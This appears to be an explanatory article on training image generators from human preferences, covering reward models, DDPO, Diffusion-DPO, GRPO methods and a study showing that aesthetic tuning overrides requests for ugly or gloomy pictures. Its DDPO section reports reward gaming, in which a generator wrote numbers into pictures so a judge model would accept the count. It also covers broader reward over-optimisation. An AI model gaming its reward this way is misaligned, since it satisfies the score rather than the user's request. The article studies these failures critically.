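# Teaching image generators an artist's taste from human feedback

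## How image generators are trained on human judgements

An image generator is a model that turns a text prompt, and sometimes example images, into a picture. People mostly steer it by describing what they want, looking at the result and changing the description. Since about 2023, developers have also recorded which finished pictures people prefer and used those records to change the model itself.

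Training on human judgements has some promise for artists, because an artist can often recognise the right picture without being able to describe it. For example, an illustrator might ask for a woman waiting at a window, get two pictures back, and immediately reject the first and keep the second. If a colleague asks why, she might say the first one is "dead". That is true to her, but it doesn't explain how to draw a third.

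Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed judgements of this kind in his 1938 Cambridge lectures on aesthetics. The blog Waggish, in *language games*, reprints a passage in which a good tailor's cutter uses only words like "too long" and "all right". Wittgenstein also discussed the "click" when everything in a work falls into place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Aesthetics*, one usually cannot specify in advance the exact conditions that will produce it. An artist interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) describes discovering that you love a suggested change only after trying it. Similarly, *MAIA* (2026) describes people who commission art as having strong feelings about what they want but lacking the terms to tell the artist.

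A model that learns from people's reactions only has to predict which picture the illustrator will keep, and it can do that without explaining anything. Wittgenstein's objection that statistics about how people react do not answer an aesthetic question therefore doesn't rule out this approach, because he was looking for an explanation.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studies texts rather than images, treats a preference as the sum of four parts: what a program can check, what a written criterion can express, what a group shares but cannot state, and a remainder of personal preference and noise. For a scientific paper, the first might be whether the experiments reproduce, the second whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives, and the third whether the presentation is elegant. A prompt can convey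 the first two parts, but the other two have to be conveyed some other way.

### What a prompt leaves open

For its 2025 report on copyright and AI, the US Copyright Office tried a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe, with some further words on lighting and style. The picture contained everything requested. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, it also contained details the prompt had left open: the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose and expression, the clothes under the robe, and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded, in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), that merely providing prompts does not make someone the author of the output. Whatever one thinks of that conclusion, the example shows that a prompt can leave much of a picture unspecified.

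Shorter prompts leave more for the generator to decide. *Draw and Tell* (2026) includes the one-word request "water", for which one generator produced a close-up of a splashing droplet and another produced a flat, rippled blue surface. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) uses prompts that deliberately omit details such as people's age, the colour of their hair and clothes, the viewpoint and the time of day, to study how the generator settles them.

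Longer prompts help up to a point. Even a small picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels, and forty words can't specify them all. An untuned generator fills in the rest using patterns from its training pictures.

### From noise to a picture

Most research on training image generators with human judgements concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps.

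It learns to do so from ruined pictures. During training, engineers take a real picture, x_0, and mix it with random noise, ε:

x_t = a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t²) · ε

The number a_t starts near 1, where the picture is almost intact, and falls towards 0, where only noise remains. A neural network receives the mixture x_t, the step number t and the picture's caption, and estimates the noise. Subtracting this estimate from the mixture and rescaling the result gives an estimate of the picture.

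Generation runs the other way, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, set out:

1. The program draws a field of pure random noise.
2. The network estimates the noise in it, given the prompt, and so arrives at a guess of the finished picture.
3. The program moves part of the way from the current state towards that guess, and adds a little fresh noise.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until no noise remains.

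The classic version takes about 1,000 steps. Later methods need far fewer, some of them only one.

The first guesses are blurry because many different pictures could lie under heavy noise, and the best estimate is an average of them. As the noise decreases, the guesses get sharper. Early steps settle the overall structure, and later steps add fine detail. In the illustrator's picture, the position of the window is settled while the image still looks like fog, and the weave of the curtain appears near the end.

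Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt, so a rater can compare several pictures made from one prompt. The rater sees only the finished pictures, so her judgement doesn't show which of the many steps went wrong. The training method has to infer that or do without it.

This kind of training makes the network better at producing pictures like those in its training data, good and bad. It doesn't measure whether anyone likes the result, so a preference has to come from another source.

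### From judgements to a score

That somewhere else is preference data, meaning records of human judgements on images. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, break such data into prompts, the images made for them, and feedback. The feedback can take several forms:

- A score is a number for one picture, say from 1 to 7.
- A yes-or-no verdict marks one picture as wanted or unwanted.
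- A choice picks the better of two pictures for the same prompt.
- A ranking puts several pictures in order, best to worst.
- A comment states in words what is right or wrong with a picture.
- A marked region shows which part of the picture the rater objects to or wants to keep.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of how much labour collecting these judgements takes. The team started with 10,000 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine generated images. Trained annotators rated each image on points such as its fit to the prompt, then ranked all the images for that prompt. Rankings are efficient to collect because each one contains every pairwise choice, so four images give up to 6 pairs and nine give up to 36. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs.

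People can't judge every picture a generator makes during training, so researchers build a reward model, a second model that learns from preference data to score new images as people would. Xu and colleagues based theirs on an existing network that relates images to text. Their reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns one number.

The difficulty is that people supplied choices and the model must supply numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one is preferred:

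P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of pictures A and B. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so it predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%.

Only the difference between two rewards matters. Rewards of 3 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 103 and 102, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own.

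Fitting the model means adjusting the scores, pair by pair, until the predicted percentages match the choices in the data. Each choice changes the gap between two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will pick A. Each choice of A then widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, as predicted, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

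The formula also makes the fairly strong assumption that one number per picture is enough. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because she looks at something different in each pair.

Researchers test a reward model on image pairs held back from its training. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs for which it correctly predicts which image a person prefers. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

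### From a score to a changed generator

A reward model can be useful without retraining the generator. One can generate a few dozen pictures, score them all and keep the best. This takes a lot of computation, since most of the pictures are discarded, and it leaves the generator unchanged. To get good pictures at the first attempt, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a trained model's weights (its internal numbers).

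The older approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The generator makes pictures, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The cycle then repeats with new pictures. Several methods compute this adjustment for diffusion models, and they differ mainly in how they trace a score on the final picture back through the denoising steps.

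Without a limit on this training, the generator will end up exploiting flaws in the reward model, which only imitates the raters. Raising the reward model's score past the point where people find the images better is called reward over-optimisation. The common remedy is a penalty, weighted by a setting called β, for departing from the original generator. In the ideal solution that Lai and colleagues derive, a 1-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of one picture over another by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, where the generator will produce little except the kind of picture the reward model scores highest.

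Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, fine-tunes a generator on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. It scores each picture by the ratio of how likely the fine-tuned generator is to produce it to how likely a frozen copy of the original is. Suppose fine-tuning has made the preferred picture twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The preferred picture's ratio is then 4 times the rejected one's, and with β = 1 the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 80% chance that people prefer it. Training adjusts the weights to raise that percentage across all the pairs.

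Calculating the exact likelihood of a finished picture under a diffusion model takes a great deal of computation, so the diffusion version of DPO uses an approximation. It adds noise to both pictures in a pair and compares how well the new model and the frozen copy estimate that noise. Training adjusts the new model's weights so that its estimates improve more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one.

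DPO is simpler than RLHF, takes less compute, and can work from a fixed file of old comparisons. But it depends more on that file, because a reward model can score pictures that no rater has seen, though its scores may be wrong. Both approaches remain in use. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a paper on filling in missing parts of images, treats a round of preference training as the normal last stage in building a large model.

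Prompt optimisation rewrites the prompt to get better-scoring images and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. *Lens* (2026), for instance, describes a language model that expands the user's request into a fuller description before it reaches the generator, under instructions to preserve the scene the user had in mind. Developers sometimes train the rewriting model on preference data too, so human judgements can shape the images. The method takes little compute and is easy to undo. But the artist's taste still has to be expressed in words, which is a problem if the artist can't describe it. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* that automatic rewriting treats the first prompt as a sufficient statement of what the user wants, and fills the gaps with what people in general tend to like.

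### Whose taste the score records

"What people in general tend to like" is average taste, found by pooling the judgements of a group of raters. Xu and colleagues openly listed departures from "average or mainstream human preference" among the faults they wanted to correct. Pooling loses information about how individual raters differ. A split of 73 to 27 between images A and B might come from a hundred people who all waver but lean towards A, or from 73 who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B. The fitted scores are identical in both cases, so in the second the model treats a minority's settled preference as uncertainty.

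Each of those 27 people has an individual taste, meaning a pattern of likes and dislikes across images. Spangher and colleagues combine individual taste with noise in the last term of their four-part sum. This is reasonable for studying what a group shares, but unsuitable when the customer is a single artist. Learning one person's taste takes many judgements from that person.

Creative intent is what a maker wants a particular work to be or do, and it may differ from what the maker generally likes. Suppose a painter who loves warm colours wants a cold picture of the harbour her brother sailed from and never came back to. The generator produces an amber version and a blue-grey one. A reward model trained on the ratings of a crowd that likes sunsets scores the amber version higher. A reward model trained on ten years of her own ratings does the same, by a wider margin. It has learned her taste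 correctly but still gets this picture wrong, because her past ratings don't show what this picture is for.

She can type "cold" into the prompt, and that will help here because there is a word for the quality she wants. The generator then produces forty cold harbours, and she rejects thirty-nine of them for reasons she may be no more able to explain than the illustrator was. To get further, a system needs her reactions to drafts of this picture. A dataset like that of Xu and colleagues cannot supply them. Its annotators judged images made for other people's prompts, so the data doesn't include what those people had in mind but didn't write down.

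## Training for the average viewer's approval: DDPO and its successors

Early work on training image generators with human judgements pooled the judgements of many people. Much of what followed builds on a method from 2023, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, tried on Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model. DDPO needs only a program that takes a finished picture and its prompt and returns a number. The team used it to fine-tune Stable Diffusion towards four different goals:

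- A small file: the reward rose as the picture's JPEG file shrank.
- A large file: the reward rose as the file grew.
- A match with the prompt: another model, LLaVA, described the picture in words, and the reward measured how similar that description was to the prompt.
- A high LAION aesthetic score: this score comes from a small model trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, on a scale from 1 to 10.

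File size is a good test because captions rarely mention it, so users can't ask for it in a prompt. Of the four goals, only the aesthetic score comes from people's taste.

### Denoising steps as actions

Reinforcement learning requires defining what counts as an action and calculating how likely the system was to take it. For a diffusion model, nobody can calculate that likelihood exactly if the action is the whole picture, so Black and colleagues treated each denoising step as an action.

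Before each step, the generator has the prompt c, the step number t and the noisy picture x_t. Its action is to produce a slightly cleaner picture, x_{t−1}. Because each step adds a little random noise, the possible results follow a bell curve whose centre and width are known, so the probability of the step it took is easy to calculate. The generator receives a reward only after the last step, when the picture x_0 is finished.

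The rule for changing the weights θ is called a policy gradient:

∇_θ J = E [ Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c) ]

- J is the average reward of the generator's pictures, and ∇_θ J is the direction in which to change the weights to raise it fastest.
- p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) is the probability of the step the generator took. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in the weights that makes this step more likely.
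- r(x_0, c) is the reward for the finished picture.
- Σ_t adds up all the steps that led to one picture, and E averages over many pictures.

DDPO first subtracts the average reward for a prompt from the reward of each picture made from it, and divides the result by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. It then makes the steps that produced a picture more likely if the picture scored above its prompt's average, and less likely if it scored below.

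Each picture took 50 steps to generate, and all of them receive the same reward. If a picture has a fine composition and a mangled paw, a high score also strengthens the steps that produced the paw. The hope is that these wrongly assigned rewards cancel out over many pictures. Each round of training used 256 pictures, and the runs continued to about 50,000 pictures in total.

### What the pictures became

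For the aesthetic score, Black and colleagues trained the generator using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. They report that it started with naturalistic images and ended with artistic drawings, although no prompt asked for a drawing. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored pictures.

The ratings probably explain this. The images that people had rated highest were mostly artworks, so the generator could easily raise its score by making its images more like art. Someone who wanted a plain photograph of a wolf would have been better off with the untuned generator. Two years later, researchers developing a newer reward model found that a related open-source predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, and retrained it for that reason.

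The change also spread beyond the training prompts. Scores rose for animals not on the list and, to a lesser degree, for objects such as toasters and chairs.

The other goals had side effects too. The generator removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left when trained to make files small, and added fine noise and sharp edges when trained to make them large. Training with LLaVA made pictures of animals washing dishes or riding bicycles match their prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more cartoon-like. In a separate test with prompts that asked for a given number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles, and LLaVA treated the text as evidence of the count.

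### Who the crowds were

The LAION score rates a picture without regard to its prompt. Several teams soon used new collections of human choices to train reward models that take both the picture and the prompt into account.

ImageReward's 137,000 comparisons came from annotators recruited through a data annotation company. Xu and colleagues call these "expert comparisons" in the sense that the annotators were trained in the annotation rules. Most of the annotators had at least a college-level education, and inspectors checked their work. The annotators rated images on fit to the prompt, technical quality and harmlessness. The resulting model predicted 65.1% of held-out choices, which is close to the 65.3% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other.

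Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the *Pick-a-Pic* dataset from a different group of people, the users of a free web application that the team built and advertised on social media. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The version of the dataset used in the team's experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

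These users were judging pictures they had requested themselves, so they knew what they had meant. The reward model, PickScore, matched 70.5% of their choices, while people who saw only the prompt and the pictures matched 68.0%. The paper calls these people experts, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Random guessing scored 56.8% because the scoring gives partial credit for ties, so PickScore is about a third of the way from guessing to perfect prediction. The remaining gap could come from ideas the users left out of their prompts, individual taste or passing whims, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure these separately.

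Pick-a-Pic includes an anonymous identifier for each user, so researchers can group the choices by person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a series of reward models. The first version used about 25,000 choices by users of the chat platform Discord. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) describe the second in *Human Preference Score v2*. They hired 57 people with no specialised training in art appreciation, instructed them to consider both universal and personal aesthetic appeal, and collected 798,090 choices.

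The team also had ChatGPT remove style words from users' prompts, because these words were often contradictory and skewed towards a few fashionable names. One user had requested the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting in the manner of two named illustrators. ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of Isis. This makes the comparison easier for annotators, but it removes much of what the user had said about the picture they wanted.

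HPS v2 predicted 83.3% of the choices in its test set. Two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, and an annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns people's average preferences and can therefore predict a person's choice better than another person would.

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) brought the series to 1.17 million comparisons and added pictures from newer generators and good photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each newly annotated pair. Their instructions were to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together and choose the picture they preferred.

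Professional artists had a narrow role in this dataset. Twenty of them judged 600 pairs, and would-be annotators had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. This test excluded people whose taste differed too much from the artists' shared judgement.

Ma and colleagues compared the reward models on four test sets. The figures are percentages of choices predicted correctly:

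| Reward model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPS v2 test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Scores cannot be compared across columns, because the raters agreed more in some test sets than in others. HPSv3 scores highest in every column, partly because it also trained on samples from the other three collections and partly because its underlying network is larger. With the older network that HPS v2 used, the same training gave only 63.5% on the HPSv3 test.

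### Training on the choices directly

DDPO needs new pictures and new scores for every update. Diffusion-DPO, which Lai and colleagues credit to Wallace and colleagues (2024), works from a fixed file of choices instead, using the comparison of noise estimates that the previous section described. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In slightly shortened notation it is:

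L(θ) = −E [ log σ( −β · ω_t · (Δ_w − Δ_l) ) ]

Δ_w = ‖ε_w − ε_θ(x_t^w, t)‖² − ‖ε_w − ε_ref(x_t^w, t)‖²

Δ_l = ‖ε_l − ε_θ(x_t^l, t)‖² − ‖ε_l − ε_ref(x_t^l, t)‖²

- The letters w and l stand for the winner (the preferred picture) and the loser (the rejected one).
- ε_w and ε_l are the noise added to each picture, and x_t^w and x_t^l are the noisy pictures at step t.
- ε_θ is the new model's estimate of the noise, and ε_ref is the frozen copy's estimate.
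- Δ_w compares their squared errors on the winner. It is negative when the new model does better than the frozen copy. Δ_l does the same for the loser.
- ω_t is a weight that depends on the step.
- β sets how strongly training resists departures from the original model.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the expression inside the logarithm is the predicted probability that people prefer the winner.
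- E averages over pairs, steps and random noise.

Suppose β · ω_t is 5,000 and both errors start at 0.1000. Both differences are then 0, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the new model's error on the winner falls to 0.0999 and its error on the loser rises to 0.1001, the number inside σ becomes 1, the probability rises to 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

This loss approximates the exact loss, which covers the whole path from noise to picture. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes the approximation as an upper bound that splits into separate steps. Each update can then use a single randomly chosen step.

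A weakness of the formula is that the loss depends only on the difference between Δ_w and Δ_l. If the error rises to 0.1001 on the winner and 0.1003 on the loser, the loss falls by the same amount as before, even though the new model is worse on both pictures.

### Higher scores and worse pictures

*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes two 2025 methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, as DDPO combined with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a technique from language models. The generator makes several pictures for the same prompt, and training compares each picture's score with the group's average. If four pictures score 5, 6, 6 and 7, the average is 6, so training makes the last picture more likely and the first less likely. The group average replaces a separate model for predicting the usual reward.

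Flow-GRPO adapts this to flow-matching generators, close relatives of diffusion models. On GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects, counts, colours and positions, it raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.63 to 0.95, and its score for positions alone from 0.24 to 0.99. These gains are impressive, but a program can check all of these properties, and they are preferences that a prompt could already express.

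When the reward comes from a model of human taste, the results are much less encouraging. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used DanceGRPO to train FLUX, a strong open generator, on a version of HPS v2. Ten trained annotators and three experts then assessed pictures for 500 prompts. Training raised all four automatic scores of human preference, but the share of pictures that the assessors rated excellent fell from 8.2% to 5.3% for realism, from 9.8% to 8.5% for aesthetics and from 5.3% to 3.7% overall. Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, though they used DanceGRPO's official settings for FLUX.

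This is reward over-optimisation. Training had moved the generator towards kinds of picture that the raters never judged, and the score for such pictures may be badly wrong.

In an earlier case, Xu and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on its own high-scoring pictures. People preferred the resulting pictures to the original generator's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

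The visible signs vary with the reward model. According to Shen and colleagues, HPS v2 leads to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed areas. Smooth surfaces with little detail, excessive gloss and bright outlines are common. Ma and colleagues trained an old version of Stable Diffusion with DanceGRPO and found that HPS v2 also produced meaningless accessories and decorative spots of light.

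Another sign is sameness, the subject of *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024). It happens because the policy gradient raises the average reward without rewarding variety. If one composition scores 7.1 and another scores 7.0, the highest average comes from always producing the first. This is a serious loss for an artist, who needs different drafts to react to.

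### Attempts to prevent it

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Black and colleagues looked through the saved versions of each generator and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated. They also cite research suggesting that the usual penalty for departing from the original model may work no better than early stopping.

Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, mixes reward training with ordinary training on captioned images. It sends the reward model's signal directly back into one of the later denoising steps, when the eventual quality of a picture is already recognisable. People preferred its pictures to those of the original Stable Diffusion 58.8% of the time. But when Shen and colleagues used their own version of ReFL on FLUX, the share of pictures with excellent realism fell from 8.2% to 5.5%.

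Better human data helps to some extent. Ma and colleagues report more natural colour, fewer distortions and fewer stray decorations with HPSv3 as the reward, though their evidence is a set of example pictures. Another option is to combine several reward models, so that one that favours dark pictures offsets one that favours saturated colours. Shen and colleagues found that this produced a compromise between the two biases without removing either.

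Their own method is semantic relative preference optimisation, or SRPO. It scores the same picture twice with the same reward model. One prompt has a wanted quality added to it, such as realism, and the other has an unwanted quality. The reward is the difference:

r = f(x) · (C_1 − C_2)

Here f(x) is the reward model's numerical summary of the picture, and C_1 and C_2 are its summaries of the two prompts. If a red tint adds 0.02 to the score under both prompts, the difference between the two scores doesn't change.

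SRPO also changes which denoising steps are trained. Methods like ReFL train the late steps, which settle colour and texture, and Shen and colleagues found that training only those steps produced the most over-processed pictures. SRPO adds known noise to a finished picture, which lets it recover a clear image from almost any step and so train the early ones too. With this change alone, people rated only 3.9% of its pictures excellent overall, a lower share than for the untuned FLUX. Adding the difference in scores raised that share to 29.4%, and 38.9% were rated excellent for realism. The average HPS score stayed at its starting value of 0.289, so it did not reflect the large improvement that people saw.

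SRPO took about 5 hours of GPU time, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO. Its main limitation for an artist is that the prompt must name the wanted quality, using a word that is common in the reward model's training data. "Painting", the most frequent style word in the HPS v2 data, worked best. "Cyberpunk", a rarer word, improved the images little overall and caused some grid-like flaws. An illustrator who can only describe a picture as "dead" therefore has no useful word to add to the prompt.

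Two methods from 2026 try to improve Diffusion-DPO. The first, APO, by Wang and colleagues, addresses its loss of quality and variety. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and the DPO loss does not distinguish changes that leave this part from changes that stay within it. The team illustrates the problem with points on a circle inside a 32-dimensional space. When they used DPO to favour the right half of the circle, the points moved right, but many also left the circle. APO penalises changes more heavily in directions where the frozen model's noise estimates are very sensitive. They report an average win rate above 60% against existing methods, with variety preserved throughout training.

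*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses less human data, starting with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human choices, about 6% of the usual number. The tuned generator then makes eight pictures for each new prompt and ranks them by the same comparison of noise errors that the DPO loss uses. The highest- and lowest-ranked pictures form a new training pair. *SAIL* mixes these pairs with human ones, trains the generator again and repeats the cycle.

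On SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.69 to 0.98, while ordinary Diffusion-DPO with about 800,000 choices reached 0.93. Its PickScore was slightly lower than ordinary DPO's, at 22.51 against 22.59. Both are automatic scores, and DanceGRPO raised scores of this kind while people's ratings fell. 50,000 choices is still far too many for one person, who would need 83 hours to make them at six seconds each.

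### A divided audience

Suppose someone solved all of these problems and built a generator that followed the crowd's judgement exactly. It would still have to turn many people's judgements into one. Take an audience whose two halves rate three pictures out of 10:

| Picture | First half | Second half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A reward model trained on ratings, like the LAION score, ranks C first, even though each person in the audience likes some other picture much more.

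Suppose the same people choose between pairs instead. The first half prefers A to C and the second half prefers C to A, so the vote is a tie. The votes between A and B and between B and C are also ties, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three pictures the same score. C has lost its lead because the question changed, even though everyone's taste stayed the same.

The tie is also fragile. If the first group grows to 55% of the audience, C still has the best mean, at 6.0 against 5.85 for A and 5.15 for B, but A now wins both of its votes by 55 to 45. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts A about 0.27 points above B. If a generator began by producing A and B equally often, training with the penalty β at 1 would make A only 1.3 times as likely as B. With β at 0.05, A would become about 200 times as likely, and the other 45% of the audience would almost never see B, which they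 rated 9.

Of the pairs that HPSv3's own annotators judged, Ma and colleagues trained only on those where confidence in the shared answer exceeded 95%. This filter is sensible if disagreement is mostly error, but with an audience like this one, it would discard every pair.

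## Asking tuned generators for deliberately ugly pictures

People whose taste differs from the majority's can still describe what they want in the prompt. In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works by asking generators for pictures that most people would call bad because they are blurred, gloomy or clashing in colour. They revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. It is a position paper arguing that training generators on average taste makes them override explicit requests.

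The team calls the effects it asked for "wide-spectrum aesthetics". The term covers poor technical quality, such as blur and noise, and things picture-makers usually avoid, such as unnatural colour. It applies only when the user asks for the effect, so an accidental sixth finger doesn't count. Users can have serious reasons for requesting these effects. The Dada artists, for example, used deliberate ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War.

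### How the test worked

Guo and colleagues took 300 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they drew two to four qualities from a list of 12 that included clarity, brightness, emotion and richness. The list came from VisionReward, an earlier reward model whose human raters had worked from written guidelines on what counts as bad. A language model, Qwen3-VL, then rewrote each caption to ask for the bad version of the chosen qualities, which the raters had been told to mark down.

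Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Qwen3-VL then judged which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. This test should be easy to pass, because the original caption contained no request for ugliness.

### What the generators did

The worst performer was DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on a version of HPS v2 and a measure of fit to the prompt. About 64% of the time, its second picture fitted the request no better than its first.

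The team also scored the pictures with HPSv3, using the original caption, so the score reflects conventional quality. A large drop in the score means the generator came much closer to what the user asked for.

| Generator | Score of the requested ugly picture | Change from the ordinary picture |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| PrefFlux (FLUX trained to follow complex prompts) | 10.2 | −2.8 |
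| Flux Krea | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 6.5 | −5.2 |
| The same, trained on GenEval | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 2.7 | −9.4 |

The team also trained a separate judge that rates each quality without seeing any prompt, and it ranks the four FLUX versions in the same order as HPSv3. This second ranking helps because DanceFlux trained on an earlier model in the same series as HPSv3, which might make HPSv3's scores less trustworthy here.

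Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore roughly halved the drop, while training it on GenEval's checks of objects and positions hardly changed the drop. So fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

Flux Krea moved furthest in its family, although its developers also trained it on preferences. They used their own team's preferences rather than a general standard, and they started from a rawer version of FLUX than Flux Dev. Either difference could explain the result.

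### Whether the scores followed the prompt

A generator trained on a reward model can learn to follow unusual requests only if the reward model scores it higher for doing so. Guo and colleagues therefore gave several reward models the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked which picture scored higher. They left out pairs that Qwen3-VL had rated as ties.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
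| HPSv3 | 38% | 0.385 |
| HPS v2.1 | 57% | 0.534 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.709 |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.713 |
| CLIP-L | 91% | 0.810 |
| BLIP-L | 97% | 0.888 |

CLIP-L and BLIP-L are older networks that match pictures to text and have had no preference training. Several reward models started from networks like these.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because, judging by the team's other figures, the requested picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten. A program that always chose the requested picture would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than PickScore and roughly the same as CLIP-L.

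AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes this advantage. It is the chance that a model gives the requested picture a bigger lead in a pair where that picture fits the prompt better than in a pair where it doesn't. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. PickScore has higher accuracy than ImageReward but no higher AUROC, and both score well below the untuned networks. The untuned networks are small, so the prompts can't have been too complicated to understand.

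HPSv3's 0.385 is below 0.5, which means it tended to give the requested picture a larger scoring lead when that picture had failed to become ugly than when it had succeeded.

HPS v2.1, one of the two signals used to train DanceFlux, is close to 0.5, so its scores carried almost no information about whether a picture met a request like these. PickScore's carried more, yet training on it still made Stable Diffusion 3.5 less responsive to them. It is probably not enough for a scorer to choose correctly between a pretty picture and an ugly one, because the generator still drifts towards prettiness if the prettiest of several attempts at a prompt always gets the highest score.

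The team ran a narrower test on emotion, editing the same face to look happy, sad, angry or afraid. According to the 2026 conference poster by Guo and colleagues, when the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry face the higher score only 19% of the time. The figure was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness, while BLIP favored the requested emotion 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. A generator trained on scores like HPSv3's would serve an illustrator badly if she wanted a grieving woman at the window, even though she can put "grieving" in the prompt. It would be even less likely to preserve qualities she can't name.

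### How far to trust the judge

Qwen3-VL both wrote the prompts and judged which pictures fitted them, so any peculiarity in how it interprets "gloomy" affects both the prompts and the judgments. To check it, the team asked 18 people to rate 10 images each from a set of 40. Their averaged answers agreed strongly with Qwen3-VL's, with a kappa of 0.80 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). With ties removed, Qwen3-VL matched the people 92% of the time.

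Forty images is a small sample. The team had also removed any images that might upset the raters, so the check leaves out some of the grim pictures that the paper is partly about. GPT-5-Chat, a second language model, agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of pairs, no more than PickScore did. The team counted GPT-5-Chat's ties as votes for the original picture, which may have lowered its agreement rate.

HPSv3's failure is too large for the judge's mistakes to explain. Even if Qwen3-VL was wrong on 8% of pairs and every error counted against HPSv3, the corrected accuracy would be only about 46%. The 64% figure for DanceFlux is less exact, because Qwen3-VL and the people agreed 85% of the time on that question, where a tie counts as a failure.

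### *The Scream* gets 5.23

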